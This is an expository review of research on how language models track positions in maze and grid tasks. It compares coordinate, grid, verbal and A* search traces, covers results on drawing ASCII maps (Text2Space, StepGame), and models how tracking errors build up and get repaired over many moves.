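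The answers in this experiment are lists of positions, so their mistakes are evidence of how coordinate logs fail. The most common error in individual steps was a jump to a cell that isn't next to the previous one. Such jumps rose from 8% of steps on 3×3 grids to 38% on 20×20 grids, while moves into walls never exceeded 8%. The notation makes jumps easy because any pair of numbers can follow any other. Jiang and colleagues attribute about 59% of the first errors in failed routes to wrong choices at junctions, 39% to local mistakes such as jumps and wall hits, and 1% to heading in the wrong general direction.

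GPT-4o solved far more mazes when a program walked the corridors, backed out of dead ends, and consulted the model only at junctions, telling it that it was at one. Success rose from 2% to 94% on 7×7 mazes and from 0% to 70% on 15×15 mazes. With a generic prompt and no automatic retreat from dead ends, GPT-4o solved only 8% of the 7×7 mazes, even though the program still walked the corridors. Both versions kept the position correct and listed GPT-4o's earlier choices at junctions and the dead ends it had found, so these aids were not enough to produce the gain. It came from the automatic retreat, from telling the model that it was at a junction, or from both together, but the experiment doesn't show which.

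### One route in several trace formats

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul et al., 2026) compares trace formats by training copies of the same model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write different traces. The experiment used 1,000 FrozenLake maps: 100 of size 3×3, 200 of 4×4, 300 of 5×5 and 400 of 6×6. A program ran each model's final list of moves and counted it as correct if the player reached the treasure without entering a hole.

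Take this 3×3 map from the paper:

```
.G.      P  player  (2,1)
.X.      G  goal    (0,1)
.PX      X  holes   (1,1), (2,2)
```

The route is Left, Up, Up, Right. Here are the first two steps in each format, slightly shortened:

```
verbal        The goal is up, but a hole blocks the way. Go LEFT.
              The goal is up or right. Go UP.

grid          .G.     .G.
              .X.     PX.
              P.X     ..X

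coordinates   Player (2,0)   Goal (0,1)   Holes (1,1), (2,2)
              Player (1,0)   Goal (0,1)   Holes (1,1), (2,2)

A*            Take (2,1).  Left (2,0): add.     Right (2,2): hole.
                           Up (1,1): hole.      Down: off the map.
              Take (2,0).  Left: off the map.   Right (2,1): done.
                           Up (1,0): add.       Down: off the map.
```

Two more formats combine the verbal trace with a grid or with coordinates, so the model explains each move and then writes the resulting map. The last format imitates A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and next takes the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated distance left. For each cell added to the list, the trace records the previous cell on the path. Once the search reaches the goal, the model follows these links back to recover the route.

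The coordinate trace repeats the goal and every hole at each step, so it is longer than a minimal coordinate log, which would update only the player's position. The grid trace also restates the whole map, in a different notation. The experiment doesn't include a minimal log.

### Larger maps and distant goals

Neuhaus and colleagues ran several out-of-distribution tests. The first used 200 maps of each size from 7×7 to 10×10. A large map doesn't have to be a hard one, because the player and the treasure may happen to be close together. Neuhaus and colleagues measure the distance between start s and goal g as

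```
d∞ = max( |s₁ − g₁|, |s₂ − g₂| )
```

which is 2 in the 3×3 example. It averaged only about 4.5 on the random 10×10 maps. The second test therefore required a distance of at least 6, which cannot occur on a 6×6 map. For the third, they trained new models on the same small maps placed at random inside 10×10 ones, so that only the distance was unfamiliar in testing.

| Map in the question | Trace | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant goals | Trained on 10×10, distant goals |
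|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% | 0% |
| Coordinates | Verbal | 91% | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% | 36% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates + verbal | 95% | 92% | 83% | 55% |
| Coordinates | A* | 98% | 89% | 74% | 62% |
| Grid | None | 82% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| Grid | Verbal | 83% | 39% | 5% | 0% |
| Grid | Grid | 90% | 47% | 19% | 26% |
| Grid | Grid + verbal | 91% | 59% | 41% | 29% |
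| Words | None | 83% | 52% | 8% | 1% |
| Words | Verbal | 86% | 58% | 2% | 0% |
| Words | Grid | 86% | 36% | 15% | 17% |
| Words | Grid + verbal | 88% | 47% | 23% | 23% |

On familiar sizes, the format made little difference. On larger maps with distant goals, verbal traces alone scored only 9% with coordinate input and 5% with grid input. Writing the state instead raised these scores to 75% and 19%, and doing both raised them to 83% and 41%. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the written state helps the model track its progress, while the verbal trace helps it choose the next move. In planning terms, the written state supports the world model and the verbal trace supports the policy. The scores fit this account, since verbal traces helped little unless the model also wrote the current state.

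With coordinate input, models that wrote no trace or only a verbal one scored close to zero on routes longer than nine moves. Models that wrote coordinates or A* traces kept some accuracy up to about 15 moves. Few training maps needed more than nine moves.

### Trace format or input format?

The 75% result comes from a model that read and wrote coordinates, and the 19% result comes from a model that read and drew grids. No model in the study read one format and wrote the other, so we cannot tell directly whether the gap came from what the models read or what they wrote.

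The models that read a description in words partly control for input format. When they drew grids, they solved 15% of the larger maps with distant goals, close to the 19% for models that read a grid. Without a trace, models scored 8% or less on this test with each of the three text inputs. Grid traces did poorly with both inputs, and no input did well by itself, which suggests that the trace format is responsible for much of the gap. The control is only partial because a description in words is not a list of coordinates, and coordinate input might have helped a model draw better grids.

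Redrawing also lowered the same models' scores in some tests. On larger maps with goals at random distances, they solved 52% without a trace and 36% when they drew grids. On 10×10 maps, the score fell from 41% to 12%. With distant goals, however, drawing grids raised the score from 8% to 15%. A plausible explanation is that a model can often find a short route without a record, so copying 100 cells at every step mostly adds chances for error, while on a long route it needs a record, even an unreliable one.

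Much of the trouble with grids seems to come from unfamiliar map sizes. Models trained on the small maps were tested on 10×10 maps with distant goals, which were seven cells away on average. They solved 4% of these maps when they read and drew grids, and 70% when they used coordinates. After training on 10×10 maps, models solved 34% with grids and 39% with coordinates when the goal was exactly seven cells away. At distances seen in training, they averaged 78% and 79%. Training on the right size thus helped grid traces a lot, as expected if the model has to learn how far apart vertically neighbouring cells are in the text. The fall in the coordinate score from 70% to 39% is harder to explain. Perhaps the models trained on small maps learned more general rules because they saw several sizes instead of one. Coordinates also kept a clearer lead when the model added verbal reasoning, with 55%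 against 29% across all the distant goals.

Small changes in notation could also affect the scores. Neuhaus and colleagues tried spreadsheet labels, such as b3 instead of (2,1). In the fixed 10×10 test with distant goals, these labels raised the score for coordinates alone from 36% to 54%, but lowered the score for coordinates with verbal reasoning from 55% to 34%. I would therefore not draw strong conclusions from gaps of ten or twenty points between individual formats.

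The choice of training examples mattered about as much. Neuhaus and colleagues trained one model on every shortest route through the same 1,000 maps, about 2,750 examples in total. With coordinates and verbal reasoning, this raised the score from 83% to 91% on larger maps with distant goals, and from 55% to 85% on the fixed 10×10 test. That model also took more training steps, although training some of the other models for longer made little difference.

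### Writing out a search

The A* traces had the highest accuracy on familiar sizes (98%) and on distant goals in the fixed 10×10 test (62%). On larger maps with distant goals they scored 74%, below the 83% for coordinates with verbal reasoning. The other traces contain only a correct route, step by step, with no failed branches. A* traces also include cells that turn out to be useless, and they show the model a procedure for choosing among the alternatives.

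Kim, Lee and colleagues had tried a related idea in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (2024), training models on grid worlds described in text to write out a search tree in coordinates before giving the route. This helped on grids larger than those in training, where models that answered directly or used a more conventional chain of thought mostly failed. Prompting alone did not produce the behaviour. In both studies the search was in coordinates, so neither shows what would happen if a model drew the map at every step.

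On larger maps with distant goals, correct answers that wrote out an A* search averaged 2,196 tokens, compared with 1,194 for grid traces, 646 for coordinates with verbal reasoning, 474 for coordinates alone and about 150 for verbal traces. These averages cover only the maps that each model solved, so they probably understate the length of traces in the weaker formats, which failed on more of the long routes. Grid traces also grow faster with map size, because they repeat every cell, while coordinate traces repeat only the holes, the player and the goal. At 10×10, correct answers averaged 1,572 tokens with grids and 598 with coordinates. Longer traces were not generally more accurate. Markdown tables with verbal reasoning produced the longest traces, averaging 3,904 tokens, but solved only 25% of the maps with distant goals.

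### Routes with many turns

High scores on larger maps depended on fairly direct routes. Most random FrozenLake maps have few holes, so a player can head for the goal and step around the occasional hole. Neuhaus and colleagues built harder tests by counting the different directions and the turns in a map's shortest route. If a map had several shortest routes, they used the lowest count. The 3×3 example needs three directions and two turns. Only 98 of the 1,000 training maps needed three or four directions, and only one needed five or more turns.

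On familiar map sizes, the model that wrote coordinates with verbal reasoning solved 61% of the maps that needed three directions and 14% of those that needed all four, while A* solved 88% and 52%. On maps with five turns, the coordinate model solved 6% and A* solved 46%. On larger maps with five turns, the coordinate model solved 2% and A* solved 11%, and with eight turns A* solved 1%. The shortest routes on the larger maps also grew from an average of 12.6 moves with five turns to 17.4 with eight, which probably explains part of the drop.

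The verbal traces may also have encouraged a shortcut. They start with the direction of the goal and switch to another direction only if a hole blocks the way. This works when a route needs a small detour, but a winding route may require the player to walk away from the goal while the direct move is still open. Neuhaus and colleagues made the text agree with the correct move in every training example, but in these cases the trace contains no real reason for the move.

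Training on 1,000 further maps that needed all four directions raised the A* model's score on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%. Its score on larger maps with five turns also rose, from 11% to 52%, although the new maps had not been chosen for their turns. The model with coordinates and verbal reasoning improved from 2% to 36% on larger four-direction maps, but lost accuracy on most of the original tests. At familiar distances in the fixed 10×10 test, for instance, it fell from 88% to 71%, while the A* model kept its average of 95%.

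### When coordinate training made a model worse

Neuhaus and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three small models from the newer Qwen3.5 family. All of them received the map as coordinates, so these results compare coordinate and A* traces but say nothing about grids. The scores are for larger maps with distant goals:

| Model | Before training | Coordinates | Coordinates + verbal | A* |
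|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 15% | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78% | 61% | 50% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26% | 90% | 87% | 88% |

Training the 2-billion-parameter model to write coordinate traces made it worse at a task it already did well. In the fixed 10×10 test with distant goals, its score fell from 64% to 26% with coordinates and to 37% with coordinates and verbal reasoning, while A* training raised it to 76%. Its score barely changed on familiar map sizes, so testing only those sizes would have missed the drop. Before any training, it solved 44% of the larger maps with five turns, compared with 11% for the older 7-billion-parameter model after A* training. Presumably, training on single correct routes replaced the model's own, more flexible method with a narrower one.

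The untrained 4B score is less reliable because it changes by 26 points depending on whether the scoring program reads the model's first or last boxed answer. After training, adding verbal reasoning to coordinates helped the smallest model but not the other two, so the older model's gain from 75% to 83% is not a general rule. A* is the only trace format that improved on the untrained score for all three models in both tests.

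### What each format makes easy

With coordinates, the model computes a move by adding or subtracting 1. Moving up turns (6,5) into (5,5), and the calculation is the same on a map of any size. Subtracting the current position from the goal gives the direction, so getting from (7,5) to (4,6) takes three steps up and one to the right. Checking for obstacles is less direct, because the model has to compare the next cell with every hole in the list. With ten holes, checking all four neighbours takes 40 comparisons, although a transformer can make many of them in parallel.

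On a character grid, the same check means looking at four symbols, but only the left and right neighbours are next to the player in the text. To record a move on a 10×10 map, the model has to change two symbols and copy the other 98 correctly.

Neuhaus and colleagues analysed the errors of models trained on the extra maps, and the failed routes fit the idea that coordinates handle obstacles poorly. When models wrote coordinates with verbal reasoning, 95–99% of their readable wrong answers were routes that ran into a hole, and the rest missed the goal. These models had learned to rewrite the full list of holes at every step. But 84–95% of the A* models' readable wrong answers also ran into holes, and the analysis doesn't cover grid traces, so we don't know whether drawing the map would have prevented these errors.

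A coordinate log can also leave out part of the state. If "left" and "right" depend on which way a walker is facing, the heading matters as much as the position. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested models on turning lists of coordinates into walking instructions. Qwen2.5 72B got every route right when directions were fixed to the grid, but only 47% when directions were relative to the walker's heading. GPT-4o fell from 89% to 67%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on both. Larger models often worked out the new heading correctly but then failed to use it in the next step.

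Coordinates also make shapes hard to see. In a second task, Sidhu and Hockenmaier listed the coordinates of coloured blocks in three dimensions and asked models what shapes the blocks formed. A vertical column, for example, is a set of blocks that differ only in height. GPT-4o scored 53 out of 100 for naming the right shapes, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87. Some models called a cube a square or miscounted its blocks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23 with prompting and 93 after fine-tuning on examples, so even a small model can learn to recognize these shapes from coordinates. The main experiments don't include drawings of the same shapes, so they don't show whether a character grid would have made the task easier.

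## What happens when the model draws the map wrongly

When a model draws a map and then answers wrongly, the cause can be an incorrect map or a misreading of a correct one, and most benchmarks score only the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues built the Text2Space dataset to distinguish these two errors, and describe it in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (April 2026). The dataset pairs each written description with a correct character grid, so a program can check the drawing as well as the answer.

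In Text2Space, the model reads a description of the relative positions of two to eight lettered objects. The objects don't move, and the model draws at most one map per question, so the results cover building a map from words but not redrawing it after each move.

### The dataset and the five conditions

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 descriptions and used 1,000 of them for testing. The average test description has between five and six objects and about six stated relations. There are eight directions, which the text may express with phrases like "left of", compass points or clock positions. A third of the questions ask for the exact direction from one object to another, and the rest ask only for the vertical or horizontal part. Only 42% of the test descriptions determine the whole layout, but every question is about a pair whose relation can be worked out from the text. For 53% of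 the questions, the description states that relation directly.

Each model answered the same questions in five conditions: with only the text, with only the correct grid, with the text and then drawing a grid after answering, with the text and drawing a grid before answering, and with both the text and the correct grid. The prompts asked only for the answer and any required drawing, so none of the models except GPT-oss-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, had room for visible reasoning.

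A program scores a drawing by turning each sentence of the description into a relation, such as "B is lower-right of A", then finding the letters in the grid and checking whether the relation holds. The score is the share of stated relations that the model drew correctly. If an object is missing, every relation that includes it counts as wrong. If the score is 44%, probably fewer than 44% of the maps are fully correct. The program compares the drawing with the text, not the reference grid, so any layout that fits the text gets full marks.

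These are the results when the model produced its drawing and its answer in one reply. The last column scores the grids that models drew before answering:

| Model | Text only | Grid only | Answer, then draw | Draw, then answer | Text + correct grid | Relations drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 39.9% | 43.6% | 36.7% | 55.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.7% | 75.3% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 78.4% | 41.7% |
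| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 83.2% | 71.1% | 66.6% | 83.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 90.1% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 92.8% | 50.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 93.3% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 42.8% |

GPT-4.1 got 85.8% right from the text, 83.8% after drawing the grid first, and 92.8% with a correct grid beside the text. Qwen3-30B got 75.0%, 66.6% and 83.7% in the same three conditions. The drawn and supplied grids use the same character notation, so the notation can't explain why drawing a grid lowers accuracy while receiving a correct one raises it. Four of the six models did better with the correct grid alone than with the text alone.

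Another advantage of a supplied grid is that the model doesn't have to write it. Huang and colleagues also ran a two-turn version that nearly controls for this. They asked for a grid, replaced the model's grid with the correct one, and then asked the question. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0% with its own grid and 93.0% with the replacement, and Qwen3-30B scored 69.3% and 82.6%.

Bad maps don't account for the whole loss, though. Qwen3-30B also fell to 71.1% when it answered before drawing, and the drawing can't have affected an answer already given. Nearly half of the model's 8.4-point drop therefore seems to come from the longer request for both a map and an answer. GPT-4.1's two-point drop could be chance in a test of 1,000 questions, but all six models did worse when they drew first and answered in the same reply. When they drew in one turn and answered in the next, five did worse and Qwen2.5-7B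 stayed level.

Huang and colleagues recorded how often each model's map agreed with its answer, which puts an upper limit on how useful the maps could have been. Even if the map was right every time it contradicted a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's maps showed the correct relation between the two objects in the question at most 64% of the time, while the model answered 75% of questions correctly from the text. For GPT-oss-20B, the figures were 79% and 93%. Both models would therefore have done worse by reading their answers off their maps than by answering without drawing.

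### Letting a program draw the map

If drawing the map is the weak step, giving that step to a program should help. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) tried this in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, using StepGame, a benchmark of stories about the relative positions of objects (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022). Some questions need only one stated relation, and others need a chain of up to ten. The language model extracted the relations from the story, a short Python program placed the objects on a grid, and the model answered from the grid.

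Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 67.0% with text to 84.6% with these grids. When Rajpal and colleagues gave the program the true relations instead of the extracted ones, the model got every question right. It scored only 72.0% when given the same relations as a plain list instead of a grid. So most of the benefit came from working out the positions, and clearer wording of the relations added little.

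The accuracy of the grids depended on how accurately the model extracted relations from the story. When Qwen3-32B extracted all the relations in one pass, it scored 69.0 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and invented relations. Extracting them sentence by sentence raised the score to 94.3. The extracted relations and grids were less accurate on SpaRTUN, another benchmark, whose stories include relations such as containment and touching. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse there with full grids (67.6%) than with text (70.0%). Grids also took more tokens to produce, with Qwen3-32B using about 19,200 per question on StepGame, compared with 2,000 for text.

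### Why drawing is harder than reading

Huang and colleagues also tested drawing and reading separately, without any questions. GPT-4.1 drew 53.6% of the stated relations correctly, and 72.5% of its statements about a finished grid were true. For Qwen3-30B the scores were 29.2% and 55.8%. The gap was between 13 and 27 points for all six models. A model that describes a grid chooses which statements to make, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

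To describe a grid, a model can compare two letters, write a sentence and move on to another pair. A mistake spoils one sentence. To draw a grid, it has to find a cell for every object such that all the relations hold at once. One of the examples in the prompts has four objects and four relations:

```
B is lower-right of A        D is right of B
C is lower-right of A        C is below B

correct      B misplaced     C misplaced
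A . .        A . B           A . .
. B D        . . D           . B D
. C .        . C .           . . C
```

In the second grid, B is one cell too high and one too far right. This puts B directly right of A, with D below B instead of beside it and C to B's lower left. Misplacing that one object makes three of the four relations wrong, so the score is 25%.

The question is where C lies horizontally relative to D, and the correct answer is "left". This follows from two relations in the text, neither of which involves A: C is in B's column, and D is to the right of B. The second grid scores only 25% but still gives the right answer. The third grid places C one column too far right. This breaks only one relation, so the grid scores 75%, but C is now in the same column as D and the answer is wrong. A drawing score can therefore be a poor guide to whether the map will lead the model to a wrong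 answer on a particular question.

The order of writing probably makes mistakes in the map more likely. A model writes the top row first, and that row commits it to which objects are highest and how far apart their columns are. If there is then no room for D, the model can't go back and add a column. A person sketching the same scene could start with B in the middle and work outwards. Since the prompts left no space for notes, most of the models had to work out the whole layout internally before writing the first cell.

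The same weakness appears outside character grids. In *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to build a network of places from navigation instructions. Unaided, it recovered about 86% of the places but only 32% of the connections between them. A procedure that finds and repairs contradictions raised the share of connections recovered to 88%, although the repaired maps had roughly four times as many places and connections as the real ones.

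Models can misplace objects even when they have only one requirement to meet. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model placed 26% of objects partly outside the room when the only requirement was to keep them inside. When told which wall an object belonged against, the same model put it there about 90% of the time.

Newer models are still better at judging a layout than at correcting one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, showed four models photographs of a scene and two renderings of its layout, one accurate and one with the objects rearranged. The models picked the accurate one 95–97.5% of the time. One of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, could then revise its own layout using the photographs, but its accuracy on sizes and positions barely changed, whether or not it also saw a rendering of its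 first attempt. Choosing between two finished layouts is much easier than moving several objects at once, and photographs add problems of depth and scale that a text grid doesn't have.

### Practice in drawing

Huang and colleagues next trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples. One copy learned to draw grids from descriptions, a second learned to describe grids, and a third learned both. None of them was trained to answer questions.

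| Training | Drawing | Reading | Answers from text only | Draw, then answer | Text + correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 55.8% | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Drawing | 67.9% | 53.5% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| Reading | 24.1% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 87.2% |
| Both | 64.6% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 86.2% |

Practice in drawing more than doubled the model's drawing score. It also raised accuracy from 75.0% to 82.2% when the model answered from text alone, without drawing. Practice in reading grids did not improve text-only accuracy. Because both copies of the model saw the same layouts, Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain came from constructing them.

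The two copies also practised different skills. The one that learned to draw had to extract every relation from 4,000 descriptions, while the one that learned to read took in grids and wrote descriptions. The gain could therefore come from practice in parsing text. Training a copy to turn descriptions into a list of coordinates, or just a list of relations, would help test this, but the study has no such control. It also covers only one model.

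The three copies then answered questions from other benchmarks, again without drawing. Task 19 of bAbI, an older set of toy problems, requires finding a route between connected places. SpartQA contains questions about scenes described in more elaborate language.

| Training | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
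| Reading | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

Drawing practice helped on all three benchmarks, but it clearly beat reading practice only on StepGame. On SpartQA, the copy of the model that had only read grids gained slightly more than the one that had drawn them, so drawing can't have produced that jump. Since any spatial training raised the score by more than 40 points, the untrained model may have been failing partly for a more mundane reason, such as the form of its answers. StepGame is better evidence, although it resembles the training data in using the same eight directions. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) reports that the hard part of StepGame for language models is linking the shuffled relations into a chain. Drawing a whole layout would exercise that skill.

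Huang and colleagues also claim that, after training, the sketches support the model's reasoning instead of misleading it, but their scores give this little support. The copy that learned only to draw answered 82.2% correctly from the text and 79.1% after drawing in the same reply. When it drew and answered in separate turns, it scored 81.3%, still below its text-only score. The copy that learned both skills scored 82.7% without drawing and 83.1% with it, a difference of four questions in 1,000. Training therefore reduced the loss from drawing from 8.4 points to about three in the first copy and to nothing in the second. On these figures, a model trained to draw does about as well or better when it answers without drawing.

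A correct grid still raised these two copies' scores to 84.9% and 86.2%, so better drawings might be worth making, but the possible gain is now only about three points.

### When the drawing and the answer agree

A wrong drawing can still be useful as a warning. If the model answers "left" and its own grid shows "right", at least one of them must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing the correct answer. The table shows how well this works when the model answers first and then draws in the same reply. The last column follows from the published figures:

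| Model | Drawing agrees with answer | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 65.2% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.2% | 87.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.1% | 88.5% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.8% | 95.0% | 61% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 75.9% | 97.0% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to draw | 73.2% | 97.5% | 42% |

For every model, answers that match the drawing are much more reliable than answers that don't. But flagging the mismatches raises many false alarms when the drawings are poor. Out of 1,000 answers from Qwen3-30B before drawing practice, this check would flag 539, including 236 of the model's 289 mistakes and 303 correct answers. After practice it would flag 268, including 157 of 175 mistakes and 111 correct answers. Checking answers may be a better use for the improved sketches than reasoning from them.

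Agreement between the map and the answer means less if the model copied one from the other. When Qwen3-30B drew the grid and then answered in a single reply, the two agreed 46.3% of the time, and 82.5% of the matching answers were correct. When it drew the grid in one turn and answered in the next, agreement rose to 58.6%, but accuracy among the matching answers fell to 75.7%, presumably because the model was reading wrong answers off wrong maps. The check also covers only the two objects in the question, so the rest of the map may be nonsense. Some descriptions are probably easier both to draw and to answer questions about, which would produce some of the link between agreement and accuracy even if the drawing added no information.

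When a model's answer conflicts with its grid, the conflict alone isn't enough to tell which is right. GPT-oss-20B's answer was right in 86% of the conflicts, so replacing it with whatever the grid showed would have lowered accuracy. When a program built the grid, using the grid was more often the better choice. In a sample of 250 StepGame questions, Rajpal and colleagues found 66 that Qwen3-32B got right only with the grid and 20 that it got right only with text. Their method for choosing between the two reached 84.4% on a larger sample, barely above the 84.0% from always using the grid. Choosing correctly every time would have given 91.2%.

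### Why drawing could still help with visualization-of-thought

GPT-4 improved with VoT even though only about a quarter of its final maps were accurate, which seems to contradict these results. Part of the explanation is that Wu and colleagues included a finished character grid in the questions for route planning, next-step prediction and tiling. GPT-4 had to copy the grid and change a few cells, and it could still refer to the original if its copy was wrong. The Text2Space models, however, had to work out every position themselves.

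Written directions are an intermediate case. The map is described in words, but the question lists the objects in snake order, so a model can draw the map one cell at a time without reconciling competing spatial relations.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found. Drawing helped most on written directions, where the model had to build the map, rather than in route planning, where it already had one. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. Cho and colleagues' version required the model to name every object along a route, which is hard without a record, whereas more than half of the Text2Space questions repeat a relation that the text states directly.

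The StepGame results show this effect within a single benchmark. These scores compare text with program-built grids as the number of relations in the chain grows:

| Relations needed | Qwen3-32B, text | Qwen3-32B, grid | GPT-5.1, text | GPT-5.1, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 91.4% | 99% | 92% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 87.8% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 86.0% | 79% | 86% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 79.8% | 58% | 83% |

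When a problem gives only one spatial relation, the model has nothing to infer, and a grid only adds a chance of error. With ten relations, the grid raises the score by 25 to 30 points. A model that draws its own grids makes more mistakes, so it would presumably need a longer chain of relations before drawing helped.

Even an inaccurate map can help a model that plans poorly without one. Wu, Wang and colleagues asked models to plan a path through a room from photographs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of cases from the photographs alone, 35.5% with its own map (a list of boxes with positions and sizes), and 97.1% with a correct map. Two of the other three models gained less from their own maps, and the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained nothing.

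## How tracking errors build up over many moves

A model that tracks a player over 20 moves has at least 20 chances to make a mistake, compared with one when it draws a map once, and each update starts from the result of the one before. The simplest estimate assumes that every update is right with the same probability p, so n updates are all right with probability pⁿ. For 20 moves, this is about 82% when p = 0.99 and about 36% when p = 0.95.

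Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that tracks each move with 95% accuracy has an even chance of getting through about 14 moves without an error. At 99% accuracy this rises to about 69 moves, and at 99.9% to about 693, so a small gain in accuracy per move can make much longer routes possible. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

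### Counting symbols instead of moves

The same calculation suggests why the format of the record could matter. Drawing a 7×9 grid 20 times takes 1,260 symbols. If a model writes each symbol correctly 99.95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9995¹²⁶⁰, or about 53%. A coordinate log of the same route contains only 40 numbers, and the chance that all of them are right is about 98%.

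This somewhat understates the grid's reliability, because a wrong symbol in a far corner does no harm if the player never goes there. If only the player's cell and its four neighbours matter at each step, there are 100 relevant symbols, and the model gets them all right about 95% of the time. However, the model copies each drawing from the previous one, so a wall it leaves out in step 2 may still be missing when the player gets there in step 15.

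The comparison also treats all symbols as equally difficult. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject this assumption for text in general. They divide n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which nearby text largely determines:

```
P(correct)  ≈  (1 − e_key)^k  ×  (1 − e_non)^(n−k)
```

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that puts key tokens at about 9% of ordinary text, and suggest that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of a correct text falls only as a power of n. If k stops growing, the chance eventually stops falling too. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the error rates for key and other tokens on a single benchmark, so their argument rests on other people's findings rather than a fitted model.

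Separating key tokens from the rest makes sense on a grid, but the number of key tokens, k, does not grow slowly there. Each move requires a new update, so k rises in proportion to the number of moves, and the probability of making no errors still decays exponentially. The separation is more useful for comparing formats. Suppose a model gets each of the two changed cells in a drawing wrong 0.5% of the time, and each copied cell wrong only 0.001% of the time. The probability that twenty 7×9 drawings are all correct is then 81%, compared with 82% for a log that records two numbers per move, each with a 0.5% error rate. On this account, redrawing the grid reduces accuracy substantially only if models make a significant number of copying errors.

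Tracking errors sometimes build up over many moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models write out the board as a list of letters after every move of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty cell. The prompt explained how to solve the puzzle. With 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini's main error on its hardest steps was leaving one red piece out of a long run of reds. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Maze drawings contain similar runs of walls and open cells. Numbering the positions might prevent these errors, but Pushkin and Abbé left that for later work.

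### Errors that persist and errors that disappear

On the 4×4 map from the first section, the player ends at (2,2) because the wall at (2,1) blocks the last move, Left. Suppose a model misses the wall, and the route then continues with Up, Up, Right, Right:

```
move     correct    wall missed
Left     (2,2)      (2,1)
Up       (1,2)      (1,1)
Up       (0,2)      (0,1)
Right    (0,3)      (0,2)
Right    (0,3)      (0,3)
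```

One mistake makes four positions wrong, even though the model applies every later move correctly. The last move happens to correct the error, because the player is already at the edge and stays put while the position the model recorded moves to the same square. Walls and edges can therefore hide mistakes as well as cause them, and a correct final position doesn't prove that the model tracked the whole route correctly.

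The model could also repair the error deliberately. Immediately after the bad move, its log puts the player at (2,1), where the original map has a wall, so rereading that map would expose the mistake. One move later, the log puts the player at (1,1), an open cell, so the model would have to recheck an older entry or replay the route from the start to find the error. Rereading its latest drawing won't help if the wall is already missing there. Older positions seem to matter inside the network too. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model's recovery after a slip in navigation relies on looking back over past positions.

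Repair is easy to add to the simple model. Let e be the chance that a correct state becomes wrong in one move, and c the chance that a wrong state becomes correct. If wₜ is the probability that the state is wrong after t moves, then

```
wₜ₊₁  =  wₜ(1 − c)  +  (1 − wₜ)e
```

The first term covers wrong states that stay wrong, and the second covers correct states that go wrong. In the long run w stops changing, which requires wc = (1 − w)e, so the share of wrong states settles at e/(e + c). Starting from a correct state, the share after t moves is

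```
wₜ  =  e/(e + c)  ×  [1 − (1 − e − c)ᵗ]
```

With a new-error rate of 1% per move, different repair rates give these shares of wrong states:

| Repair rate c | After 20 moves | After 100 moves | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

So even a weak ability to repair errors makes a large difference on long routes. The formula gives the chance that the last state is right, which is all the final answer requires, while pⁿ gives the chance that every update was right. *MarkovScale* (2026) and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) apply the same two-rate model to a language model that repeatedly revises its answer to one question.

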